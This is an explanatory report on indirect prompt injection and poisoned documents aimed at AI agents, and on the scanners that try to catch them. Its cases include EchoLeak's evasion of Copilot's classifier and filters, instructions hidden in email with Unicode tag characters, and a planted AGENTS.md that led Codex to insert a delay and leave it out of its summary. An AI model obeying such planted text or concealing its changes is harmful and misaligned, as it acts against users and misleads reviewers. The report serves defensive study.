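# Poisoned documents, artifact scanning and scan evidence in red-team tests of AI agents

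## How a document can redirect an agent, and what a scanner does about it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, which are programs that read files, fetch web pages, send email or run commands. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user. A poisoned document is a file in which one of those people has put content meant to change what the agent does next. The best-known form of this attack is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in material the agent will read rather than sending them to the agent directly. A scanner is a program that inspects a file, or any other artifact an agent takes in or produces, and reports whether it appears to contain malicious content.

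*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the term "prompt injection" to September 2022. The first indirect case in its survey is from February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues made Microsoft's Bing Chat act on text planted in web pages. Agents have since gained access to mailboxes, calendars, payment systems and command lines, so a sentence in a file can now trigger actions in those systems as well as a strange answer.

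### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's quotation saved in a shared folder. The agent program sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model does not have the quotation yet, so it replies with a request to call the file reader. The program runs the file reader, adds the returned text to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then either writes the summary or requests another tool, such as an email search for last year's price. The model's context is all the text it has available when it chooses its next step.

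*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls. Codex resends the conversation so far with every query, so a document the agent read at its second step is still in the context at its fortieth, unless Codex has compressed the history to save space.

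Developers of ordinary software declare the libraries it depends on, and can check signatures and look for known flaws before anyone runs the program. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent will read. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent picks up its dependencies while it runs, and that every retrieved document is one of them.

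When the quotation arrives, the agent already has whatever access the user gave it for the job, such as a logged-in mailbox and permission to send, so an attacker who wrote the quotation needs no password. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, calls this steering of an agent's legitimate permissions "capability abuse" and distinguishes it from attacks that must first get a model past its own refusals. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the attacker as needing a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An agent that can only summarise may mislead its reader, but it cannot send the mailbox anywhere. The sinks that matter most are sensitive actions, which are tool calls with an effect outside the conversation, such as a payment or an outgoing email.

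### Why the model keeps no firm line between data and instructions

In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever treating the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives instructions and data together as one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate, the model receives that line in the same form as the recruiter's instructions. David C thinks it quite possible that the weakness will never go away entirely, and recommends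 treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them.

Developers use tags to mark which parts of the context come from the user and which are tool output, and the user's text is supposed to carry more authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether those tags govern how a model represents a passage internally. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers, or probes, to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning, and still scored 85% when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text, so style outweighed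 the label. The probes' measurements also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where they measured the most.

An agent does not obey every command it reads. When Ye and colleagues tested models as agents, plain injected commands succeeded in at most 2% of trials on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26%. They attribute the resistance to familiarity with known attacks, and cite human testers who reach success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a low attack success rate on a public benchmark is weak evidence that a model will resist new attacks.

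### Instructions, false facts and forged metadata

A poisoned document can redirect an agent without containing any instructions. In an example from *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents, the agent makes a transfer by following the user's plan step by step, but takes the destination account from material that an attacker controls.

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* measured how often false statements alone can mislead search agents, using agents built on gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The researchers took 641 difficult research questions, chose a wrong answer for each, and generated authoritative-sounding documents to support it. When they put a supporting document straight into the search results, the agents gave the planted answer to about 80% of queries, and it made little difference whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth. When the gpt-oss-120B agent had to find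 the document among more than 100,000 clean ones, it gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time. That agent answered only 21.9% of the questions correctly even with no poisoned documents in the collection, so the figures may overstate the danger for questions with plentiful good sources.

A third kind of document forges the labels an agent uses to decide what to trust. Choi, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft introduced this attack in July 2026 in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. For example, a tool might return emails as records. The mail service fills in the sender's address, which the agent may reasonably trust, but anyone can write the body. The attacker writes a body that imitates the layout of the tool's records, and the model mistakes part of it for a second email from a trusted colleague.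 The tool still correctly stores one email from one stranger. The error arises in the model, which infers structure from likelihood and accepts even imperfect imitations that a conventional parser would reject.

Choi and colleagues state the difference formally. In slightly simplified notation, I is the instructions in the context, T is the trusted data, U is the untrusted data, A is the attacker's addition to U, and M is the model's output. The symbol ≈ means "almost the same as".

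Instruction injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

Agent data injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

In the first case the model acts as if the attacker's text were part of its orders. In the second its orders stay intact, and it carries them out on forged data. (Choi and colleagues class both as indirect prompt injection, which stretches a term that usually implies planted instructions.)

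One of their demonstrations used a product review on a shopping page. A user asked Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browsing agent, to summarise the reviews, and the agent clicked what it took for a link to more of them, which placed an order. The agent had asked for confirmation first, but did not say which element it was about to click. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection*, a post on the group's site, that the attack still worked with Claude Opus 4.8.

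A scanner that looks for commands can miss such a document because the document may contain none. Choi and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with an agent running GPT-5.2 (the December 2025 version). Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, flagged 326 of 935 instruction attacks and none of 108 data injections. Without any added defence, the attack success rate (the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) was 0.2% for instruction attacks and 49.1% for data injections. With Prompt Guard 2, the rate for data injections was 50.0%.

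Checking the agent's actions instead of what it reads helped little. A second scanner, AlignmentCheck, compares proposed actions with the user's request, but it missed 94 of the 108 attacks because the actions matched the request. Only the strict version of CaMeL, a design that tracks where each value came from and restricts its use accordingly, stopped every attack. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%, a drop that few users would accept.

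### The promptware kill chain

Once the text is in the context, its effect depends on what the attacker wants and what the agent can do. Brodt and colleagues (January 2026) call the malicious input "promptware" and divide an attack into seven stages, borrowing the "kill chain" from conventional malware analysis.

1. Initial access: the planted text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past its trained refusals, as in a jailbreak.
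3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model survey the files, tools and services within reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives in a mailbox, a document store or the agent's memory, and comes back in later sessions.
5. Command and control: the agent fetches fresh instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker obtains the result, for example stolen files, a payment or code running on the victim's machine.

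Brodt and colleagues warn against reading this as a fixed sequence. Attackers may skip stages, merge them or run several at once, and if the planted text asks only for things the model would do anyway, initial access may be enough. In a Lawfare essay that shares the paper's title, *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that had no reconnaissance or command-and-control stage. Researchers planted text in the title of a calendar invitation. The text stayed in the calendar until the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, and the assistant then opened Zoom and streamed video of the user.

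Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Longer chains, which cross four or more stages, account for at least 21 of these according to the abstract and at least 15 according to the introduction. The paper's tables give 22: none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 after that. The introduction's figure therefore matches only the last period. No case crosses more than five stages. The sample consists of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the growth is better evidence of what has become possible than of what attackers usually do.

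Security teams run authorised tests of such attacks. A red-team chain records one test attack as an ordered series of steps, from the document's entry to its final effect. The seven stages provide names for these steps, and a scan of the incoming file covers only the first.

### Scanner families and where they work

Scanners differ in what they take as input, and that largely settles where in the workflow they can sit.

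| Scanner family | What it inspects | Usual place in the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Text, compared with known phrases and encodings | After text extraction; before a memory write |
| Text classifiers | Text in short segments, scored by a small trained model | After text extraction, before the text joins the context |
| Language models used as readers | Text together with the user's request, or the whole context | After text extraction; before a memory write or a sensitive action |
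| Checks of file structure | The original file, with its hidden parts, comments and metadata | At intake, before text extraction |
| Trial runs in a sandbox | What a test agent does with the artifact in an isolated environment | At intake, before the artifact reaches a working agent |

The first three families work on the text that software extracts from a file, which can differ from the page a person sees. PDFs, for example, can hold text that no reader notices. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a web survey by Khodayari and colleagues that confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions, roughly 70% of them in parts of the page's code that a browser does not display. A text scanner can catch these only if the extraction step kept them. A structure check can detect that a file hides something, but it cannot interpret the hidden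 words.

Pattern rules take little compute and are easy to audit, but David C cautions against relying on them because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways. Small classifiers generalise somewhat better, and a language model that reads the document can also compare the text with the user's request. That comparison matters when a sentence's meaning depends on its setting. An instruction to delete earlier output, for example, belongs in a disk-utility manual but is suspicious in a news item. Rai built 120 pairs in which the same sentence is harmless in one setting and hostile in the other. A small language model tuned for the task classified both versions correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for a public classifier and 17.5% for a keyword filter.

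A scanner has more information to work with at later positions. It can examine what the agent is about to save for future sessions before a memory write, and compare a proposed tool call with the user's request before a sensitive action. Brodt and colleagues assign different defences to these points, including filters on content entering a data store, human approval for writes to long-term memory, and checks of intent before a tool runs. As the AlignmentCheck result shows, a late check also fails when the forged data make the wrong action look right.

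Some scanners test a skill by observing an agent that uses it instead of reading the skill's text. A skill is a folder of written instructions that gives an agent a new ability. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a sandbox that logs the actions the test agent carried out or attempted, along with its processes, network traffic and file changes. One run without suspicious events does not show that a skill is harmless, because the agent chooses which actions to attempt. A suspicious event may also have a cause other than the skill. *SkillSentry* (2026) addresses this second problem by running each task twice from the same starting state, with and without the skill, and counting only the effects that appear only in the run with the skill.

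### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a small test whose results illustrate the standard measures. The test used 50 business documents generated by a language model, and 30 of them contained planted instructions.

| | Scanner flagged it | Scanner passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Harmless documents | 2 | 18 | 20 |

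Recall is the share of poisoned documents that the scanner flags, here 22 of 30, or 73.3%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags, here 2 of 20, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, here 22 of 24, or 91.7%.

Measuring attack success rate requires an agent as well as a scanner. If the 22 flagged documents were withheld, and an agent working on the eight poisoned documents that got through did what the attacker wanted in three cases, the attack success rate for the whole system would be 3 in 30, or 10%. Some authors report a substitute. Rai, for example, uses the term for the share of malicious items that the scanner fails to flag, which would be 8 in 30 here, or 26.7%. That figure counts every miss as a successful attack, although the model may ignore the text, and it doesn't measure what any agent did.

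Precision depends heavily on how common poisoned documents are. Three fifths of the test set was poisoned, a far higher share than in any ordinary inbox. If the same scanner checked 10,000 documents, ten of them poisoned, it would flag about seven of the poisoned ones and 999 harmless ones, a precision below 1%. For this reason, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compares scanners at a sensitivity that lets each flag no more than 1% of harmless items. Even at that 1% limit, a scanner would raise about 100 false alarms on the 10,000 documents.

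False alarms are also more likely to interrupt a task when an agent reads several tool outputs, since one flag can stop the job. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present and passed the results to 15 classifiers. One of them, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of these harmless outputs at its default setting, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. It even flagged a routine message confirming a changed password.

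A scanner's recall on one test is a poor guide to its recall on another. In Rai's comparison, pattern rules reached a recall of 68.8%, ProtectAI's public classifier 88.8%, and Rai's own tuned language model 99.4% with a false positive rate of 2.6%. The test documents came from the same generating process as the tuned model's training data. On an outside collection of documents that contained invented facts but no commands, the tuned model's recall fell to nearly zero. The same ProtectAI classifier caught 0.5% of the attacks when Liu tested it on AgentDojo under the 1% limit, a much stricter setting than Rai's.

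A scanner's score on a single benchmark can be misleading. Under the 1% limit, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a public collection of poisoned emails, tables and code answers, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The scanner that did best on agent tasks, a classifier from Horizon-Labs, was trained on text shaped like tool outputs, with no data from the benchmarks. It caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo attacks and all of those in a second agent benchmark, with almost no false alarms, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. Liu advises teams to test a scanner on their own agent's tool outputs and to find out what it was trained on. Liu regards the detection rates as upper limits because all of these attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew which scanner was in use could lower the rates.

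## Emails that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs designed an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot to get past a scanner they knew was in place. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. One email from an outsider could make it send internal data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft fixed it before the details came out in June 2025.

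### How EchoLeak worked

Writing for Aim Labs, Ravia (2025) explains the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox and other company data stores and puts passages that seem relevant into the model's context. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email covering many routine office subjects, so that some ordinary question would probably retrieve part of it. The email instructed the model to put the most sensitive information from its context in the web address of an image. When the chat window displayed the answer, the browser requested the image and thereby sent the data to the attacker.

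The victim didn't have to click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question, because the email does nothing until Copilot retrieves it. In their academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) therefore assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally.

Aim Labs got past several Microsoft safeguards along this path. A classifier checked incoming content for prompt injection before the model received it, but Aim Labs avoided detection by wording the instructions as a request to the human recipient, with no mention of AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common format. A browser policy blocked images from unapproved domains, but one approved Microsoft domain hosted a service that would fetch outside addresses on request. Aim Labs also included a request not to mention the email, so Copilot left it out of the sources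 it normally lists.

A scan therefore took place, and the poisoned email passed it. Ravia gives no score or log from the classifier, so readers cannot tell whether the email passed narrowly or easily. Ravia argues that such emails are inherently hard to detect because the same sentences could be a genuine request to a colleague. Ravia instead proposes looking for outside text that makes a model draw on internal data, which Aim Labs calls an "LLM scope violation". The company has built a product on that idea, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

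According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft began partial repairs by April 2025 and completed a fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft's advisory, available in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, with no action required from users. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to the vulnerability record at GCVE (2025), while the US National Vulnerability Database, which treats the damage as confined to Copilot, rated it 7.5.

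Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" from a production system, but they also report that nobody found evidence of exploitation in the wild. Both statements can be true only if the exfiltration was Aim Labs' own demonstration rather than a theft. EchoLeak proves that the whole chain worked against a commercial product with its defences switched on. After EchoLeak was fixed, Microsoft reported another injection flaw in Copilot that let an unauthorised attacker extract information, in its June advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

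### The invoice email of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 Sublime Security, which sells email protection, observed an invoice fraud with an added instruction for AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarises the company's findings. Most recipients were financial controllers. They saw an email that appeared to come from a co-founder or chief executive of their own organisation, above an invented chain of replies. The email concerned an invoice for about $88,000, with a 10% discount that was about to expire, from a real cybersecurity company that the attackers were impersonating.

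An agent reading the same mailbox could receive one more sentence, in which the attackers told it to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the recipient's own organisation. They did not ask for a payment or any data. If the attack worked, the accounts team would receive the invoice from the controller's mailbox, as though the controller had forwarded it.

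The attackers hid the sentence by placing it in a part of the email's HTML styled to take up no visible space, and by writing it in characters from the Unicode Tags block. Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, and this block holds an invisible counterpart for each ordinary letter, digit and punctuation mark. Mail programs generally display nothing for these characters, but software that reads the raw text can convert them back to ordinary ones.

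| Part of the email | What the recipient saw | What software could extract | What a mail scanner could flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and thread | A senior colleague continuing a conversation | The display name, the real sending address and the text of the supposed replies | A first-time sender and a fabricated thread |
| Request | An urgent invoice with a discount | The same words | A financial request from an untrusted sender |
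| Hidden sentence | Nothing | A run of tag characters, which decode to an instruction | Invisible styling, tag characters and wording addressed to an agent |
| Body as a whole | The visible text | The visible text and the hidden sentence | A mismatch between displayed and extracted text |

Trent's list of what Sublime's system picked up includes, in some form, every signal in the last column except the mismatch. A scanner can find a mismatch by producing both versions of the message and comparing them. Microsoft (2026) describes how its Defender product can produce one of these, the text a person would see, by taking a picture of the message and reading the words from it. But a mismatch is weak evidence by itself, because legitimate newsletters often hide text too, such as the preview line that an inbox shows next to the subject.

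If the software between the mailbox and the model discards tag characters, the hidden sentence never enters the agent's context. Otherwise, the result depends on the model. When Sublime tried the email on several models, some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some flagged an injection and advised the user to report the message. Trent does not name the models or give the number of runs, and none of the three reported outcomes was a forwarded invoice.

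### Scanning at the mail gateway

Sublime caught the October email at the mail gateway, where security software inspects messages before an agent can read them. Trent points out that a scanner there does not need to be integrated with every agent that might later read the mailbox. It also has the complete message, including the HTML and headers, and any record of earlier mail from the sender. Much of this is lost once an agent program reduces the email to plain text.

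Microsoft recommends removing invisible characters before a scanner looks for suspicious words, because one such character in the middle of a word can prevent a match. It also recommends treating tag characters as a warning sign. To do both, a scanner has to check for tag characters before removing them, or it loses the evidence that someone tried to hide something. Microsoft also advises removing invisible characters from email before it reaches an AI assistant.

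Several of the signals in the October case are unrelated to AI. A fraud filter that predates AI assistants might have blocked the email because of its unfamiliar sender and fake thread. Such a block would protect the recipient, but it would show that the scanner recognised the hidden instruction only if the scanner's record included which signals fired. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the disguise lay in the wording, according to Ravia, so checks for invisible styling and odd characters would probably have found nothing.

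On 7 October 2026, Barracuda, another seller of email security, described a campaign that put one lure in the attachment and another in the body. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attachment was password-protected and the email contained the password. The recipient could open the file, but conventional scanners can miss threats in such attachments. Hidden text in the body could lead an assistant to describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, prompting a recipient who had overlooked the email to go back and open it.

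The sample also looked trustworthy by conventional standards. It had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, came from a public-sector domain and had a favourable spam score. A gateway that relies on reputation could let it through, even though the hidden text was in a part of the message that a scanner can read. Barracuda did not state how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email in which hidden text told the summarising assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. This attack can work even if the assistant cannot make payments, because an employee who trusts the summary makes the transfer.

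Web pages reach an agent without passing through a mail gateway, so a scanner would have to inspect them when the agent's web tool fetches them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns, reported by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, that placed poisoned pages high in search results. One page imitated the documentation of a Python software library. Its hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave them steps for paying the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and the attackers wanted agents to treat it as the genuine site. The attackers positioned the text off-screen or put it in metadata that search engines and other programs read.

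Zscaler then tested its own agent on the pages with 26 different models, and four of them made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. In the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model was wrong when it could compare the fake with the genuine site, so having a trusted reference mattered more in this test than the choice of model.

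### Hidden text aimed at filters

Much of the hidden text in criminal email is meant to influence the security software that sorts the email, so the attack can succeed without an AI assistant reading the text. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026), Scholten and Filar wrote that almost all of the prompt injections Sublime had been seeing in the wild were attempts to trick AI security tools into returning a harmless verdict. Both work for Sublime, which sells a product that protects inbox agents, so their statement is somewhat more credible because it plays down the threat to those agents.

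SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a September 2025 email that posed as a Booking.com invoice and contained a hidden passage instructing a language model to classify it as benign. Other attackers pad the message with hidden innocent text, which contains no instructions for an agent to follow. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) puts the number of phishing emails with such padding at more than a million.

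Sublime Security's product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, uses "direct" injection for attacks on agents and "indirect" for hidden text that targets security filters. By the usual definition, both kinds are indirect. A count of "indirect" attacks from Sublime therefore cannot be used as a count of attacks on assistants.

Even the person who finds hidden text in an email may not be sure of its purpose. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* reports that a researcher who examined a Gmail phishing email in 2025 thought its hidden passage closely resembled a prompt injection, but told readers it might also be noise or a false flag.

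### Large counts of hidden text

The number of scanner hits can differ greatly from the number of attacks on agents, as Microsoft's experience in February 2026 shows. Its researchers had written a rule that detected tag characters in email, to find hidden instructions for AI systems. The first version kept flagging harmless messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because Unicode encodes those three flags with tag characters. After the researchers excluded these emoji, most of the remaining hits came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and people testing the technique.

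On 8 February the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and on the busiest days well over two million. The wave lasted about three months, with pauses at weekends. In a sample the researchers opened, spammers offering business loans had inserted a single invisible tag character into words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them. The sample contained no instructions for AI. The rule had worked as designed, but counting its matches as prompt injections would have overstated their number by more than a million a day. Other layers of Microsoft's filtering, such as sender reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters.

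In an April 2026 study, Google searched for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, a web archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Most of the matches were harmless, and many were research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google therefore used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. The remaining passages were mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and requests that AI systems stay away. A small number of pages had instructions for stealing data, and some had commands for deleting a user's files, but most of these seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

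The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the number of pages behind that percentage, so the group could have started very small. The archive omits most social media and contains no email. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also studied web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the survey that Rai cites for about 15,300 confirmed instructions. They note that site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, may have written the instructions, so that total is not a count of attacks either. Neither study shows how many emails carry instructions for assistants.

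### From an observed attempt to a proven effect

A captured email proves that someone wrote and sent it. The decoded sentence in the October invoice also clearly shows that its author hoped an agent would read it. To show that an agent read and forwarded the email, an investigator would need the hidden text in the agent's context, the tool call that forwarded the email, and the mail server's entry for the forwarded copy. Even these records might not show why the agent forwarded it. A company may well set up an agent to pass invoices to accounts payable, and that agent could have forwarded this one even without the hidden sentence. Running the same agent on a copy of the email without that sentence would help to distinguish the two explanations.

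Zscaler's experiment includes the missing action, because its agent made payments. But Zscaler chose the agent, gave it the means to pay and sent it to the page, so the result of four models out of 26 applies to that setup. The experiment did not measure how many agents with access to money came across the page on their own, or whether any of them paid.

The security company Darktrace wrote in May 2026, in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims so far. Trent and Mascellino identify no organisation whose assistant obeyed one of the emails they describe. Wescott, a specialist, told IT Brew about a few dozen distinct emails with hidden text seen in a single week, all apparently meant to get past filters, but said, "We did not see it work."

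The shortage of known victims is limited evidence of safety, because email-security companies see messages arrive but usually cannot see the logs of the assistants that read them later. Users may also notice little to report after a successful attack. Reddy and Gujral note that an EchoLeak victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image. Microsoft could judge EchoLeak better because it runs Copilot and could search its own records, but its advisory does not explain how it concluded that nobody had exploited the flaw.

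## Project files that change a coding agent's task

An instruction to an AI assistant looks out of place in an invoice email, but it may be normal in a software project, where developers write files that tell coding agents how to work. In 2025 NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, used such a file, created after the job began, to divert OpenAI's coding agent Codex from what its user had asked it to do.

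### What AGENTS.md is for

AGENTS.md is a text file where developers write what an agent should know about a project, such as its coding conventions and which tests to run after a change. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads these files before it does any work. It reads one from the user's settings and others from the project's folders, and the file closest to the folder it is working in overrides the rest. OpenAI says more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks have adopted the format since August 2025. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a similar file called CLAUDE.md.

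OpenAI's standing instructions for Codex, which nieta-zjj reproduces in *System Prompt of Codex b7026d92*, require the agent to obey any AGENTS.md file that covers the code it is changing. They also ask it to respect the file's rules for describing a pull request, which is a proposed code change that other people review before it is merged. The user's direct instructions take precedence over the file, according to the copy of OpenAI's text in *prompt to read AGENTS.md files*. These rules apply regardless of who wrote the file.

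*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on securing coding agents, treats both AGENTS.md and README files as untrusted. The main difference is that an agent opens a README when it needs one, while AGENTS.md enters the context automatically.

### NVIDIA's test of Codex

For NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the team wrote a tiny program that prints a greeting, along with a malicious library for it to use. The team then asked Codex to change the greeting. NVIDIA does not name the model behind Codex or give the number of runs. According to OpenAI (2025), Codex launched in May 2025 running on codex-1, a version of its o3 model adapted for software work.

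NVIDIA reports no scan at any stage, so the last column of this table lists what a scanner could have inspected.

| Step | What happened | What a scan could have inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Installation | A setup script fetched the library | The library's source code, including the text of the future AGENTS.md |
| 2. Start of the task | Codex received the request in a fresh environment | The project's own files, with no AGENTS.md among them |
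| 3. File creation | The library ran and wrote AGENTS.md | The new file |
| 4. Redirection | Codex read the file and followed it | The file's text as it entered the context |
| 5. Code change | Codex added a five-minute delay to the program | The changed lines |
| 6. Pull request | Codex left the delay out of its summary | The summary, compared with the changed lines |

In the planted file, NVIDIA told Codex to add the delay, ignore the user's request, and describe the pull request as if it fulfilled that request. The modified program NVIDIA published still has the old greeting. Codex also added a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay, as instructed. OpenAI's rule that the user comes first did not protect the user.

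NVIDIA says that the build step ran the library. But in the code it published, the library writes the file only when the program calls it, so installing the library would not have been enough. NVIDIA also doesn't explain how Codex found a file that appeared midway through the task. According to OpenAI's current documentation, Codex gathers its instruction files once per run, at the start. But in the system message published with *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI told the agent that AGENTS.md files can appear anywhere in its working environment, which may have prompted it to look for them.

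### Where a scan could have acted

Scanning the library before installation could have prevented everything that followed. A scanner reading the source code could have found a block of instructions for an AI agent and code that writes them to disk only in Codex's environment. A trial run would have been less useful. The library did nothing unless it found a setting specific to Codex, so it would have looked harmless in an ordinary sandbox.

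A scan of the repository at the start of the task would have missed the attack, however good the scanner. The project contained a few lines of harmless code and a reference to the library, whose code Go normally stores outside the project folder. A clean result would have been correct for those files, but it couldn't cover a file the library had not yet written.

To catch the file, a scanner would have had to run again after the library created it and before Codex read it. The same applies to any instruction file that changes during a task. A record of the file's hash and the scan time would show whether the agent read the version that the scanner passed. The scanner would also have to check the files on disk. NVIDIA notes that the new AGENTS.md was untracked, meaning that version control was not yet recording it, so a check limited to committed changes would have missed it.

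This file would have been easy to recognise because it contained instructions for the agent to prioritise it over the user and to conceal the agent's work. A new or altered instruction file is a weaker signal by itself. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) notes that users sometimes ask agents to record what they have learned in such files. An alert on every change would therefore also flag ordinary work.

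The last opportunity to catch the change came before merging. Anyone who read the changed lines would have seen a five-minute delay and a strange comment above it, but a reviewer who relied on the summary would have seen neither. The comment was also an injection attack on any AI system that summarised the change, so an automated reviewer would have needed protection from it.

### OpenAI's objection and NVIDIA's reply

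NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added to an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would see the delay in the diff, the line-by-line comparison of old and new code. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the existing risk and planned no changes. NVIDIA published the case on 20 April 2026, according to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026).

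The objection is strong. An attacker whose library runs inside a program can already execute code there. NVIDIA's library could have paused the program without an agent or an instruction file, and it could have tried to edit the source code directly. NVIDIA calls OpenAI's assessment fair.

NVIDIA replies that a compromised library can now redirect the agent as well as run its own code. It told OpenAI that AI-assisted attacks can adapt to their target and that manual review of diffs has limits. Plain-language instructions could apply to code that the attacker has never seen. The agent's change would also stay in the project after the developers removed the library, under a description they had reason to trust. The test supports this last point better than the one about unseen code, because NVIDIA tried only one fixed change in a toy program.

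OpenAI's objection is weaker if an attacker can influence AGENTS.md without first running code. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that researchers at the security company Novee attacked automated coding workflows through GitHub issues, which are public reports that users file about a project. In the Codex workflow, a writable AGENTS.md could carry the attacker's instructions from one stage to the next. OpenAI then separated the stages in its own repository and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input.

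Anthropic reacted differently to a case closer to NVIDIA's. After Cisco showed that a malicious software package could alter Claude Code's global memory files, which affect every project, Anthropic blocked that route, according to Gadgil and colleagues.

### Whether newer agents obey planted instructions

Gadgil and colleagues tested four newer models in July 2026, with ten trials for each attack. They planted their instructions in a simulated user's files beforehand, so the results do not show how easily an attacker could plant them. In early attempts, they found it hard to get agents to overwrite their own instruction files by showing the agents outside text. NVIDIA's library did not rely on an agent to do this, because ordinary code wrote the file.

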